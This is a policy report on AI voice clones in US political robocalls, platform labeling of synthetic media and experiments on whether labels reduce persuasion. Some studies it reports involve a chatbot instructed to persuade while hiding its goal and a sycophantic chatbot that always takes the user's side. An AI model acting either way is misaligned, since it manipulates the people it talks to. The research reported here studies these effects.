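The ruling does not cover calls in which a person reads a script written by AI, because the voice is human. It is less clear whether the ruling covers calls from a volunteer who speaks through software that changes their voice into the candidate's as they talk. The FCC did not discuss live voice changers, and either side could cite the ruling. A person is speaking, which seems to put the call outside the commission's reasoning, but the commission also said that the act covers technology that uses an audio clip to make it appear that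 a real person is on the line.

### The proposal for a spoken AI notice

In August 2024, the FCC proposed filling the largest of these gaps. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), anyone making a call with an AI-generated voice would have to disclose this clearly at the beginning. When asking for consent, callers would also have to tell people that it might cover AI-generated calls. The proposal applied to calls on any subject, so it would have covered campaign calls too.

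The commission defined an AI-generated call as one using "any technology or tool to generate an artificial or prerecorded voice" or text by computational means. It did not set the wording of the notice, and asked whether a special tone or an icon on the phone screen might work better. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls from the same caller.

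The case for a notice is strongest for political calls to landlines, although the FCC did not put it this way. Those calls need no consent, so the listener's only protection is the caller's name, which does not reveal that the voice is fake. "Paid for by Citizens for a Better State" followed by a fake of the governor's voice sounds like an endorsement from the governor. The notice would come before the message, so the listener could hang up or discount what followed.

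The FCC also had stronger legal authority for this proposal than for its proposal on broadcast ads. The TCPA requires the agency to set "technical and procedural standards" for systems that send artificial or prerecorded voice messages, and under the law those messages must already identify the caller. This may explain why Brendan Carr, who had voted against the broadcast proposal two weeks earlier, voted for this one, as RCR Wireless reported.

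The costs of requiring separate consent for AI calls would fall mostly on callers who already follow the rules. Banks and other large companies have collected consent for automated calls over many years, and the FCC asked whether they could keep relying on it. If not, they might have to ask millions of customers again or risk lawsuits over calls that had been legal. The commission also asked whether separate consent would confuse people, who might think they had refused all synthetic voices and then receive an older kind of robocall.

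The definition was broad, like the one in the broadcast proposal, so people might hear the notice mostly on harmless calls, such as pharmacy reminders, and stop paying attention to it. Commenters also worried about people with disabilities who use synthetic voices to speak by phone. The FCC proposed to exempt them from the consent and identification rules without requiring proof of disability, though it acknowledged that scammers might try to abuse the exemption.

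A notice requirement would not have stopped Kramer, who lied about the caller's number and identity and would hardly have disclosed that the president's voice was artificial. But a missing notice is easier to prove than an intent to suppress votes, the kind of charge on which the New Hampshire jury acquitted him. The requirement would therefore help a regulator after the call, though not the voters who had received it.

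The FCC also asked about tools that might help when a caller hides the use of AI. Google was testing a feature that analyzes calls on the user's phone and warns the user if a conversation sounds like a scam. The company OriginStory was developing a way to certify at the moment of recording that a voice came from a human. Software that analyzes calls could catch callers who ignore the rules, but the commission warned of "significant" privacy risks. A scam detector might also miss a political fake, since the fake Biden call did not ask for money or a password.

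By the summer of 2026, the FCC did not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposed notice requirement. Under Carr, it has focused on phone companies. In April 2026, Carr complained that some of the carriers where calls originate were not vetting their customers well enough, and in July the commission proposed changes to its robocall database and its system for authenticating caller ID. These measures address the failures at Lingo. They would probably do more than a spoken notice against a caller like Kramer, but they do nothing about a properly identified campaign that uses a voice clone.

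The commission has also considered loosening the rules for callers. In October 2025, it proposed amending the requirement that a prerecorded message give a telephone number, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

### What the McLaughlin decision changed

On June 20, 2025, the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's ruling on AI voices without mentioning it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.*, the justices held by six votes to three that trial judges are not bound by the commission's reading of the TCPA, as the law firm Steptoe (2025) explained. Many judges had considered themselves bound by it, even if they thought it wrong. A judge hearing a TCPA suit must now decide independently what the act means.

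The 2024 ruling remains in place, but a defendant can now ask a trial judge to disagree with it. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists it among the FCC positions that defendants may challenge. Within weeks of *McLaughlin*, two trial courts reached opposite conclusions on the same day about a different question, how the act applies to text messages (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025).

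The FCC's opinion no longer settles whether an AI-generated voice is "artificial". This hardly matters for an ordinary robocall, since a recorded clone is a prerecorded voice whether or not a judge considers it artificial. It matters when software generates speech during the call, because the plaintiff then has to show that the voice is artificial.

Courts will probably uphold the FCC's reading. A voice produced by a machine is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, and in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023) the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". A defendant could argue that Congress in 1991 had in mind machines that recited a fixed message, not software that answers questions. The provision on home lines supports that argument a little, because it covers artificial voices used "to deliver a message", but the provision on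 mobile phones does not use that phrase.

The decision could also help people who arrange calls without placing them. The FCC said in 2015 that a person can "initiate" a call by being closely enough involved in it, and defendants can now dispute that too. In the New Hampshire case, the magistrate judge relied on another principle, that a person is responsible for what their agents do, to hold Kramer liable for calls that Voice Broadcasting and Life had placed. *McLaughlin* is unlikely to protect consultants from that reasoning.

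The National Consumer Law Center's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* argues that Congress expressly told the FCC to write rules on artificial and prerecorded calls, and let consumers sue to enforce them. If that is right, the existing duty to identify the caller is fairly secure, and an AI notice would have a better chance in court as a regulation than as an interpretation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

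### One cloned message, five ways of calling

Suppose a campaign for governor clones its opponent's voice to make a recording in which the opponent promises to close the state's rural hospitals, a promise the opponent never made. The campaign robocalls voters from its own number and truthfully identifies itself at the start. The recording does not mention AI, and none of the voters have agreed to receive the campaign's robocalls.

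| How the campaign calls | Does the TCPA treat the voice as artificial or prerecorded? | Is the voter's consent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Robocall to a mobile | Yes, prerecorded | Yes |
| Robocall to a landline | Yes, prerecorded | No, within the limit on exempt calls |
| Volunteer dials a mobile by hand and plays the recording | Yes, prerecorded | Yes |
| Volunteer dials a mobile by hand and reads the script aloud | No | No |
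| AI agent calls a mobile and talks in the cloned voice | Yes, artificial, if the court agrees with the FCC | Yes, if the court agrees with the FCC |

The robocall to mobile phones is the clearest violation. Ten thousand calls would expose the campaign to $5 million in damages, or $15 million if the court found that it had acted knowingly. The same deceptive recording sent to landlines would be lawful under the TCPA.

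A campaign does not avoid the consent rule by having a volunteer dial the number and then play the recording. The rule depends on the voice as well as the dialing, and the soundboard decision covers human callers who choose when to play a clip. A volunteer who reads the script aloud avoids the rule entirely, but hearing a stranger claim that the opponent made a promise is less convincing than hearing the promise in the opponent's voice.

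The AI agent could do the most harm, because it could answer the voter's questions in the opponent's voice and invent further promises. The voter's claim also depends most on the FCC's interpretation in this case. On a landline, the agent would not need consent even if the court accepted that interpretation, because the noncommercial exemption covers artificial voices too.

Federal law does not require the campaign to say that the voice is a clone in any of these versions, though a state rule such as Louisiana's may. A voter who calls a number printed on a flyer and reaches the same AI agent has even less protection, because the TCPA applies only to calls that the campaign makes.

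## How platforms label synthetic media

Large social media platforms now add notices to some synthetic media that users post, whereas a robocall carries a notice only if the caller speaks one. Platforms identify synthetic media in three ways. The uploader can declare it, the platform can read a mark that the AI tool left in the file, or the platform's software can classify it as AI-made based on the picture or sound.

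### When the uploader declares it

YouTube asks everyone who uploads a video to choose Yes or No under the heading "AI use", and it labels the video if they choose Yes. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires a Yes for realistic AI material that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a scene that never occurred. One of its examples is a public figure shown admitting to a theft when they made no such admission.

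The rule exempts fantasy scenes, beauty filters and cloning one's own voice for a voiceover. A candidate could therefore post a video narrated by their own clone and answer No. Colorado's law, read literally, would require a notice on the same video.

Self-disclosure fails when uploaders don't declare synthetic media, and the people with the most to hide have the least reason to answer honestly. When creators repeatedly fail to disclose, YouTube may label or remove their videos, or suspend the creators from its revenue-sharing program. The threat of losing revenue matters to a professional channel but does little to deter an anonymous account opened shortly before an election to attack a candidate.

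AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* shows how much AI-generated content can go unlabeled on a platform. The group, which audits online platforms, found 354 TikTok accounts that had published more than 43,000 posts, almost all of them AI-generated. The accounts left about half of their AI content unlabeled, and the group estimated that TikTok itself was labeling less than 1.38 percent. These were mostly spam accounts, not campaigns, but a campaign's anonymous supporters could use the same methods.

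### Marks that the AI tool leaves in the file

The second route relies on data in the file rather than the uploader's honesty. The main standard for this data is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and Microsoft. An AI tool that follows the standard adds a signed record to each file it produces, identifying the tool and marking the content as AI-made. When someone uploads the file, the platform can read the record and add a label automatically.

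For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Before posting it, they confirmed that its record named OpenAI as the issuer, mentioned Sora and marked the clip as made with generative AI.

Some tools use a simpler field called Digital Source Type, part of a photo-metadata standard from the IPTC, the news industry's standards body. Others add a watermark, such as Google's SynthID.

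Metadata is easy to lose. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, reported that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform removed the metadata, and that cropping the video did too. Neither takes any skill, and a person might do either for innocent reasons.

All eight platforms that The Washington Post tested stripped the Content Credentials metadata from its clip. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, downloaded their own test posts and found that most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. So if someone downloads a labeled fake from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform will often receive a file with no metadata to read. The tag that Colorado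 requires would probably disappear in the same way.

Watermarks are more durable, but they help only if the platform looks for them. YouTube and TikTok say they read C2PA metadata. Meta refers more vaguely to industry-standard signals, and X names no method.

This route can also label too much. A photographer who uses an AI feature to adjust the color of a genuine picture may leave a mark in the file. Meta therefore puts an "AI info" label on the post only if the marks show that AI created the content. If they show only that AI modified it, viewers have to open a menu to find out. This keeps the label off the photographer's post, but the same rule seems to apply to a genuine photograph into which somebody has used AI to insert a second person.

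### Detection software

If a file carries no mark and the uploader doesn't disclose that it is synthetic, the platform has to judge from the content. Detection software learns from examples to tell synthetic material from genuine recordings, and its results are always estimates.

YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that from May 2026 it would use "new internal signals" to label videos when the uploader had not said whether they used AI. It did not explain the signals. An uploader who thinks the software is wrong can usually remove the label by answering No to the question about AI use. The label is permanent if YouTube's own AI tools made the video, the file carries C2PA metadata, or YouTube's staff reviewed the video.

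Letting uploaders overrule the software is reasonable because it will sometimes mislabel genuine footage. But someone who strips the metadata from a fake and then rejects the automatic label can keep the video unlabeled until a person at YouTube looks at it.

False alarms matter because platforms handle so many genuine videos. Suppose that 1 percent of a million uploaded clips are synthetic, and detection software catches 95 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the genuine ones. It would correctly label 9,500 clips and wrongly label 19,800, so about two labels in three would be mistakes. If 11 percent of the clips were synthetic, only about one label in seven would be wrong. A company can reduce false alarms by making the software more cautious, but the software will then miss more fakes.

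In 2025, The Washington Post described commercial detection tools as unreliable and said social platforms had not widely deployed them. Meta and YouTube have since added automatic detection but have not published its error rates.

Voters who ask a chatbot whether a image, recording or video is AI-generated will not get much help. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August. Most of the popular chatbots tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. General chatbots are not specialized detectors, so the tests provide little evidence about YouTube's software.

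### The rules for ordinary posts

A video that a campaign posts without paying to promote it is subject to the same rules as anyone else's. Platforms' policies differ most in what uploaders must declare. The entries for TikTok and X are based on an inspection of their policies and apps by Rijsbosch and colleagues in August 2026.

| Platform | What the uploader must declare | How the platform finds other synthetic media | Where the label appears |
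|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images | Meta's own AI tools; marks in the file | On the post, or in a menu if AI only modified the content |
| YouTube | Realistic AI content that changes what viewers would believe happened; AI music | YouTube's own AI tools; C2PA metadata; detection software | Below a long video or on top of a short one; in the description if the content is unrealistic or only slightly altered |
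| TikTok | AI-generated or heavily edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people | TikTok's own AI effects; C2PA metadata | On the post |
| X | Nothing, though a label is available | Not disclosed | On the post |

Meta's disclosure rule has an odd exception for images. Facebook users must declare a fake video of a candidate in handcuffs, but not a fake photograph of the same scene. Meta may still label the photograph if it finds a mark in the file identifying it as synthetic.

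In January 2026, X had no specific measures for labeling AI content apart from Community Notes, according to a UK parliamentary briefing that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. By August, users could label their own posts and X was adding some labels automatically. X also bans certain kinds of deceptive synthetic media.

The labels are short. Instagram's reads "AI info" and X's reads "Made with AI". TikTok's wording depends on whether the creator or the platform applied the label. YouTube sometimes adds the source of its information, such as OpenAI. None of these labels shows which words or pictures are synthetic, and the notice on the Talarico video had the same weakness. They also differ from the sentences that New York and Colorado require, so a campaign that relied on a platform's label alone would not satisfy either state's law.

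### The rules for paid political ads

Meta and Google have separate rules for political advertising. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to declare photorealistic images, photorealistic video and realistic audio made or edited with another company's generative AI tools. They must do so if the material shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, invents a realistic person or event, or alters footage of a real event. Because the ad rule includes images, a campaign that pays to promote the fake photograph of a candidate in handcuffs must declare it.

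Meta's rule used to cover anything "digitally created or altered" in these ways, whatever the software. Meta narrowed it to generative AI tools in the same revision that announced automatic detection for ads from June 1, 2026. An interview deceptively re-cut with ordinary editing software, like the one in the ad about Evan McMullin, might have needed a declaration under the old wording but no longer does.

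Google's *Political content* policy still requires a declaration for "synthetic or digitally altered" material that falsely depicts real or realistic-looking people or events. It exempts changes that don't affect the ad's claims, such as cropping or color correction. Under this wording, an ad would need a declaration if it used an AI-inflated crowd to suggest that a candidate is popular.

Google's rule depends on its definition of an election ad. In the United States, the definition lists federal, state-level and territorial offices, political parties, and state ballot measures, but not mayors or city councils. A deepfake of a mayoral candidate who holds no other office may therefore fall outside the rule.

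On both platforms, the advertiser starts the labeling process. A Google advertiser ticks a box headed "Altered or synthetic content". Google then generates the notice for ads that play before or during videos, and for ads in feeds and Shorts on mobile phones. For every other format, the advertiser must also put a prominent notice in the ad.

Meta's automatic label is much less prominent. When its software finds AI content in an ad, "AI info" appears on the "About this ad" screen, which viewers open from a three-dot menu. Meta says a label will sometimes also appear next to the word "Sponsored" at the top of an ad.

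Few people open such menus. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that in 29 days of October 2024, Facebook displayed "AI info" labels on unpaid posts more than 380 billion times, and users clicked or otherwise acted on them about 26 million times, or roughly once per 15,000 displays. If people opened the menu on a political ad at the same rate, viewers would see its AI label about 70 times for every million times the ad was displayed. The real figure could be lower, because the users in Meta's count had a visible label to click.

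The platforms also penalize violations differently. Meta rejects an ad if it decides the advertiser should have disclosed AI content, and may penalize advertisers who repeatedly fail to do so. Google warns advertisers at least seven days before suspending their accounts for breaking its policy. An advertiser who first broke it in the last week of a campaign could still have an account on election day, although Google can reject individual ads.

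Platforms ban some content even when it is labeled. In the United States, Meta does not allow ads that discourage people from voting, so the fake Biden message would have broken its rules regardless of whose voice it used.

### Recordings with no picture

Voice clones are cheap to make, and platforms have focused less on them than on video. Meta has the clearest rule on synthetic audio. Its examples of ordinary content that needs a label include an audio file of two people talking and a short video with a realistic AI voiceover. Its political-ad rule also covers realistic audio.

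Google requires advertisers to add their own notice in formats it does not label automatically, including audio ads. One wording it suggests is "This audio was computer generated." YouTube's rule for ordinary uploads covers videos that make a real person appear to say something they did not, so it applies to a cloned voice over a still picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that, of the four platforms they studied, only YouTube explicitly pointed out synthetic sound, for example with an "Auto-dubbed" note in the description.

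TikTok's rule refers to realistic-looking scenes or people, so it is harder to apply to a cloned voice over a black screen. In May 2024, TikTok (2024) said it would soon read Content Credentials on audio-only files, as it had begun to do for images and videos. X has no rule requiring users to declare synthetic media of any kind.

Provenance metadata is also likely to work less well for voices. People usually have to combine a cloned voice recording with a picture before posting it, and the editing software may not carry over the record from the voice tool. A platform that checks only the finished video could then find no record that the voice was cloned.

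### How often the labels appear

Platforms label less synthetic media than their policies require. Since October 2025, journalists and academics have tested them by posting material they knew to be synthetic and counting how much of it the platforms labeled. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has done this twice.

| Test | What the testers posted | How much the platforms labeled |
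|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | Only YouTube disclosed it, in the description |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts, or 33 percent |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67 percent each, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
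| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools, in 59 uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 36 uploads, or 61 percent: Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

In the first Indicator test, Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own AI tools. TikTok labeled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos. Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved by March.

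Much of the trouble in March came from incompatible marks. IPTC (2026) explained that Meta's image generator used the Digital Source Type field, while OpenAI and Google put the equivalent information inside a C2PA record. Instagram appeared to read only the first and LinkedIn only the second. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret Google's more complex version of the C2PA record. The IPTC recommended that AI companies use both marks in every file, which would take little effort.

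Instagram did far better in the September test, when it labeled all five uploads from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It may have started reading C2PA records between the tests. But the March test also varied the device used for uploading, which affected the results, and the September test was small.

In September, 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark, but the platforms did not always label them. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it did not label either OpenAI file, though both contained that metadata. YouTube did not label videos from Grok and OpenAI that had C2PA records. It did label a Luma video that had only a visible watermark, which its detection software may have caught.

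All of these tests were fairly easy. The testers used well-known tools and did not try to hide what they were doing, whereas someone spreading a deceptive fake could crop the file, re-save it or use a tool that adds no mark. However, the platforms may treat an empty account that posts a burst of AI files differently from a typical user. None of the tests included a voice recording without a picture, so they provide no estimate of how often platforms label voice clones.

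In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 recent posts by other people from the same four platforms, using search terms such as "war", "police", "trump" and "politician", plus a few about AI itself. Three researchers then examined a random sample of 500 by eye, with at least two judging each post.

The study used the EU's definition of a deepfake, which is wider than the one in most US election laws because it includes realistic fake places and events as well as people. Of the 400 sampled posts found with general search terms, 43 were deepfakes by this definition, and the platforms had labeled 14 of them, or 33 percent. With so few cases, the true rate for posts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 percent. The deepfakes in the whole sample, including those found with AI search terms, had a median of 160,000 views.

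The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they could see clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had marked as genuine or unclear carried a platform's AI label, and the researchers could not tell from looking at the posts whether those labels were correct.

Not all of the labels in the data were directly visible to users. On Instagram, 60 percent were, and the rest appeared in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. On YouTube, 82 percent were directly visible, and on TikTok and X all of them were.

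### Europe's marking rule and the end of political ads there

Some of these failures begin with the companies that make AI tools. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on everything their systems produce. It also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose this visibly. Both duties have generally applied since August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until the beginning of December to comply with the marking duty. The September tests therefore took place before that duty had fully taken effect.

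The duty to visibly disclose deepfakes does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. A party or a paid consultant would have to disclose one, but a supporter who made a deepfake at home and posted it might not.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 define deepfakes fairly broadly. The person or event shown need not exist, as long as it plausibly could. This definition would cover an invented rally crowd, which a US law limited to identifiable candidates would not. Under the guidelines, users of AI should also consider everyone likely to see the material, including people with weaker digital skills, and not just an average viewer. An ad that a US court might excuse as obvious satire could therefore need a disclosure in Europe.

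The expectation that platforms label synthetic media comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, not from Article 50, which does not require platforms to show a label. The Act obliges very large platforms to reduce serious risks, including risks to elections. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure, but platforms may choose others. The Commission's election guidelines recommend labels that stay attached when people share the content again. Platforms tend to strip marks after upload, which works against that recommendation.

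American voters could benefit indirectly from Article 50. A company that marks its output for European customers has little reason to build an unmarked version for everyone else, so platforms in the United States will probably receive more marked files. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make information about a file's AI origin "conspicuously available", according to The Washington Post. Neither law can help when someone makes a fake with a downloadable model and removes the marking step.

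Meta and Google have stopped selling political ads in Europe, so there is no European evidence on labels for these ads on their platforms. Meta ended ads about politics, elections and social issues in the EU on October 6, 2025, except for voting information from election authorities. Google bans ads that meet a 2024 EU regulation's definition of political advertising, except for official announcements.

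The two companies have also stopped accepting ads about state and local elections in parts of the US. Neither accepts them in Washington, and Google does not accept them in Maryland either. In those races, the state's deepfake law can still apply to ordinary posts, television and radio, but the services that refuse these ads have no paid ads for it to regulate.

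## Whether labels reduce persuasion

A voter can read a label and still be persuaded by the ad. Researchers test for this by showing some people labeled synthetic media and others the same media without the label. Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe that a fabricated event took place, but they barely affect how much a political argument changes people's opinions.

### Five effects a label could have

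If an ad shows a synthetic version of a governor admitting to taking a bribe, a label could affect whether viewers notice that software made the ad, whether they believe the governor confessed, what they think of the governor, how they intend to vote and whether they share the ad. Researchers measure these outcomes separately because a label can change one without changing the others. For example, a viewer may accept that the confession is fake and still like the governor less, or doubt the video and still share it because it is funny.

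It also matters whether researchers ask people to rate a message or measure whether it changed their minds, because the messages people rate highly are not always the ones that persuade them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, describes one in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI than when it attributed the same arguments to a human. To measure persuasion itself, researchers ask for people's opinions before and after they see the message.

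### Labels on arguments

The cleanest tests of persuasion use written policy arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that the message was "generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some were told that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author. On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The label also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

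The AI label raised the share of participants who thought AI had written the message from 31 percent with no label to 94.6 percent. Older participants reacted somewhat differently, shifting their views about three points less when the message was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as written by a human expert.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, drew 3,861 British adults at random from postal addresses, a better sample than the volunteer online panels most such experiments use. Participants read an article about universal basic income styled like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

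The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not detectably change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was much smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so the effect may fade as people become familiar with the technology. The survey was from mid-2024, when more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

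*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults each chatted with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The experiment ran in late July 2026. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. Participants had not overlooked the label, since 97.8 percent of those who saw it recalled it afterward.

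A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added. The chatbot was instructed to argue for a stated position, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide that goal. Attitudes in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. Participants were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more in their minds, and viewed the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly.

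Requiring political ads to disclose their intent may do little to reduce persuasion, because viewers already know that a campaign ad is meant to win their vote. Earlier research on sponsored posts suggests that disclosing an obvious purpose adds little. The chatbot's purpose was also partly known, since the researchers had introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Much of the disclosure's effect may therefore have come from revealing the instruction to conceal the goal, but the experiment tested the disclosure only as a whole and cannot isolate that part. Such a notice is more promising for an AI agent that phones voters than for a television spot, though the sponsor would have to write it and could describe the purpose misleadingly.

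### How to show that an effect is small

A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that the label had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test is designed to distinguish these two cases. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest difference they would consider meaningful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 3.7 points in either direction, or 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average).

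They then ran two tests on Δ, the true difference in persuasion between the labeled and unlabeled groups. The first tested whether the data ruled out a reduction of 3.7 points or more (Δ ≤ −3.7), and the second whether the data ruled out an increase of 3.7 points or more (Δ ≥ 3.7). Rejecting both leaves only differences between −3.7 and 3.7 points.

With the usual 5 percent error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval fits inside the limits. After adjusting for differences between policies, the estimated difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The interval is well inside the limits, which shows that the label's effect was small, not just that the study failed to detect one.

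The result is only as strict as the limit, and a cut of 3.7 points would have removed 29 percent of the chatbot's effect, which a campaign would notice. The interval is more informative because it makes a cut of more than about two points, or 16 percent, unlikely.

Gallegos and colleagues' confidence interval allows a similar reading, although they did not run an equivalence test. It ran from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so a label that removed more than about 18 percent of the message's effect would be hard to reconcile with their data. A smaller reduction remains possible, and it could matter in a close election if millions of people saw the message.

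The difference between trust in a source and its influence matters most when a study reports that warnings "do not work". In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything they measured. A stronger banner, saying the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", lowered trust in it but did not detectably make people less sure that they were right.

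The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. For the stronger banner, the confidence interval on that last outcome extended to a reduction of 0.19, beyond that threshold. The study therefore does not rule out a small benefit from the banner.

### Labels on fabricated events

A policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a fake confession can persuade viewers only if they think it happened. Experiments with fake images and videos are therefore closer to what deepfake laws cover, and in them labels have a larger effect than in experiments with policy arguments.

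*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts implied that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while under arrest in New York, or that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. After some unrelated tasks, participants said whether they believed the claim.

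Every label tested reduced belief, though the effect was modest. Across all the labels, belief fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.21 means that about 58 percent of people who saw no label believed the claim more than the average person who saw one, compared with 50 percent if labels had no effect.

The plain "AI-generated" label did not clearly reduce people's stated willingness to share, however. Its estimated effect was −0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. People share posts for reasons other than believing them. The experiments also relied on survey answers and did not observe actual sharing.

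Video confessions have a much stronger effect than the images did, and warnings remove only part of it. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video that looks secretly filmed in a bar, in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admits taking a bribe. Some participants read beforehand that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". After watching, participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

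The second of their three experiments, with 275 people in the United States, gives the fullest comparison:

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake with no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake with a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake with a warning that this video is one | 0.62 |
| Control video, with noise covering the confession | −0.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control. The specific warning cut that increase to 0.91 points, a reduction of a little over 60 percent. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the exact reduction is uncertain. A similar pattern appeared in the third experiment, which showed 223 people in the UK a different story, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat.

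The deepfake still influenced people who accepted the warning. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 52 of the 75 who saw the warning and the deepfake said that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what it showed. The experiment also asked whether Carter was suitable for a public position, which is closer than guilt to a voter's opinion of a candidate. Warned viewers of the deepfake rated Carter clearly less suitable than people who had seen the control video.

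The main weakness of these experiments is that John Carter is a fictional official. Participants had to judge his guilt from a video that was fake within the story, and some may have assumed that the story was about a corrupt official. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations. Participants also knew nothing else about Carter, while voters usually know something about a governor.

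*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used larger samples, with 1,250 UK participants in each of two experiments. The deepfake showed an invented witness on a podcast accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. The warning described the video as "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false". It reduced judgments of guilt in both experiments, but warned viewers still judged the politician more guilty than did people who had seen no video.

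In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions. Even with both the warning and the voiceover, the video kept about half its effect. A law like Colorado's, which covers fake depictions of candidates, would probably not require a label on the video, because Whittaker never appears in it.

According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands found that deepfakes lowered support for real politicians even when viewers realized the videos were fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

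### Wording about process and wording about deception

Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how material was made with labels that warn it may deceive. In their first experiment, a label saying that the post contained media "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. A label saying that the media had been "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" lowered it by 0.27. A label headed "False", which referred to a review by independent fact-checkers, lowered it by 0.23, but the difference between its effect and the AI label's could be due to chance.

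In the second experiment, the researchers separately varied whether a label said that AI had generated the image and whether it said that the image "could mislead people". A label that said both reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest drop they reported. This was no more than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

These labels resemble wording that sponsors and states already use:

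| Wording in use | Closest label in the experiments | Drop in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI GENERATED", on the NRSC's Talarico video | Generated using AI | 0.14 |
| "This video has been manipulated", required in New York | Altered, manipulated or fabricated | 0.27 |
| "Has been edited" and "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", required in Colorado | Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | 0.28 |

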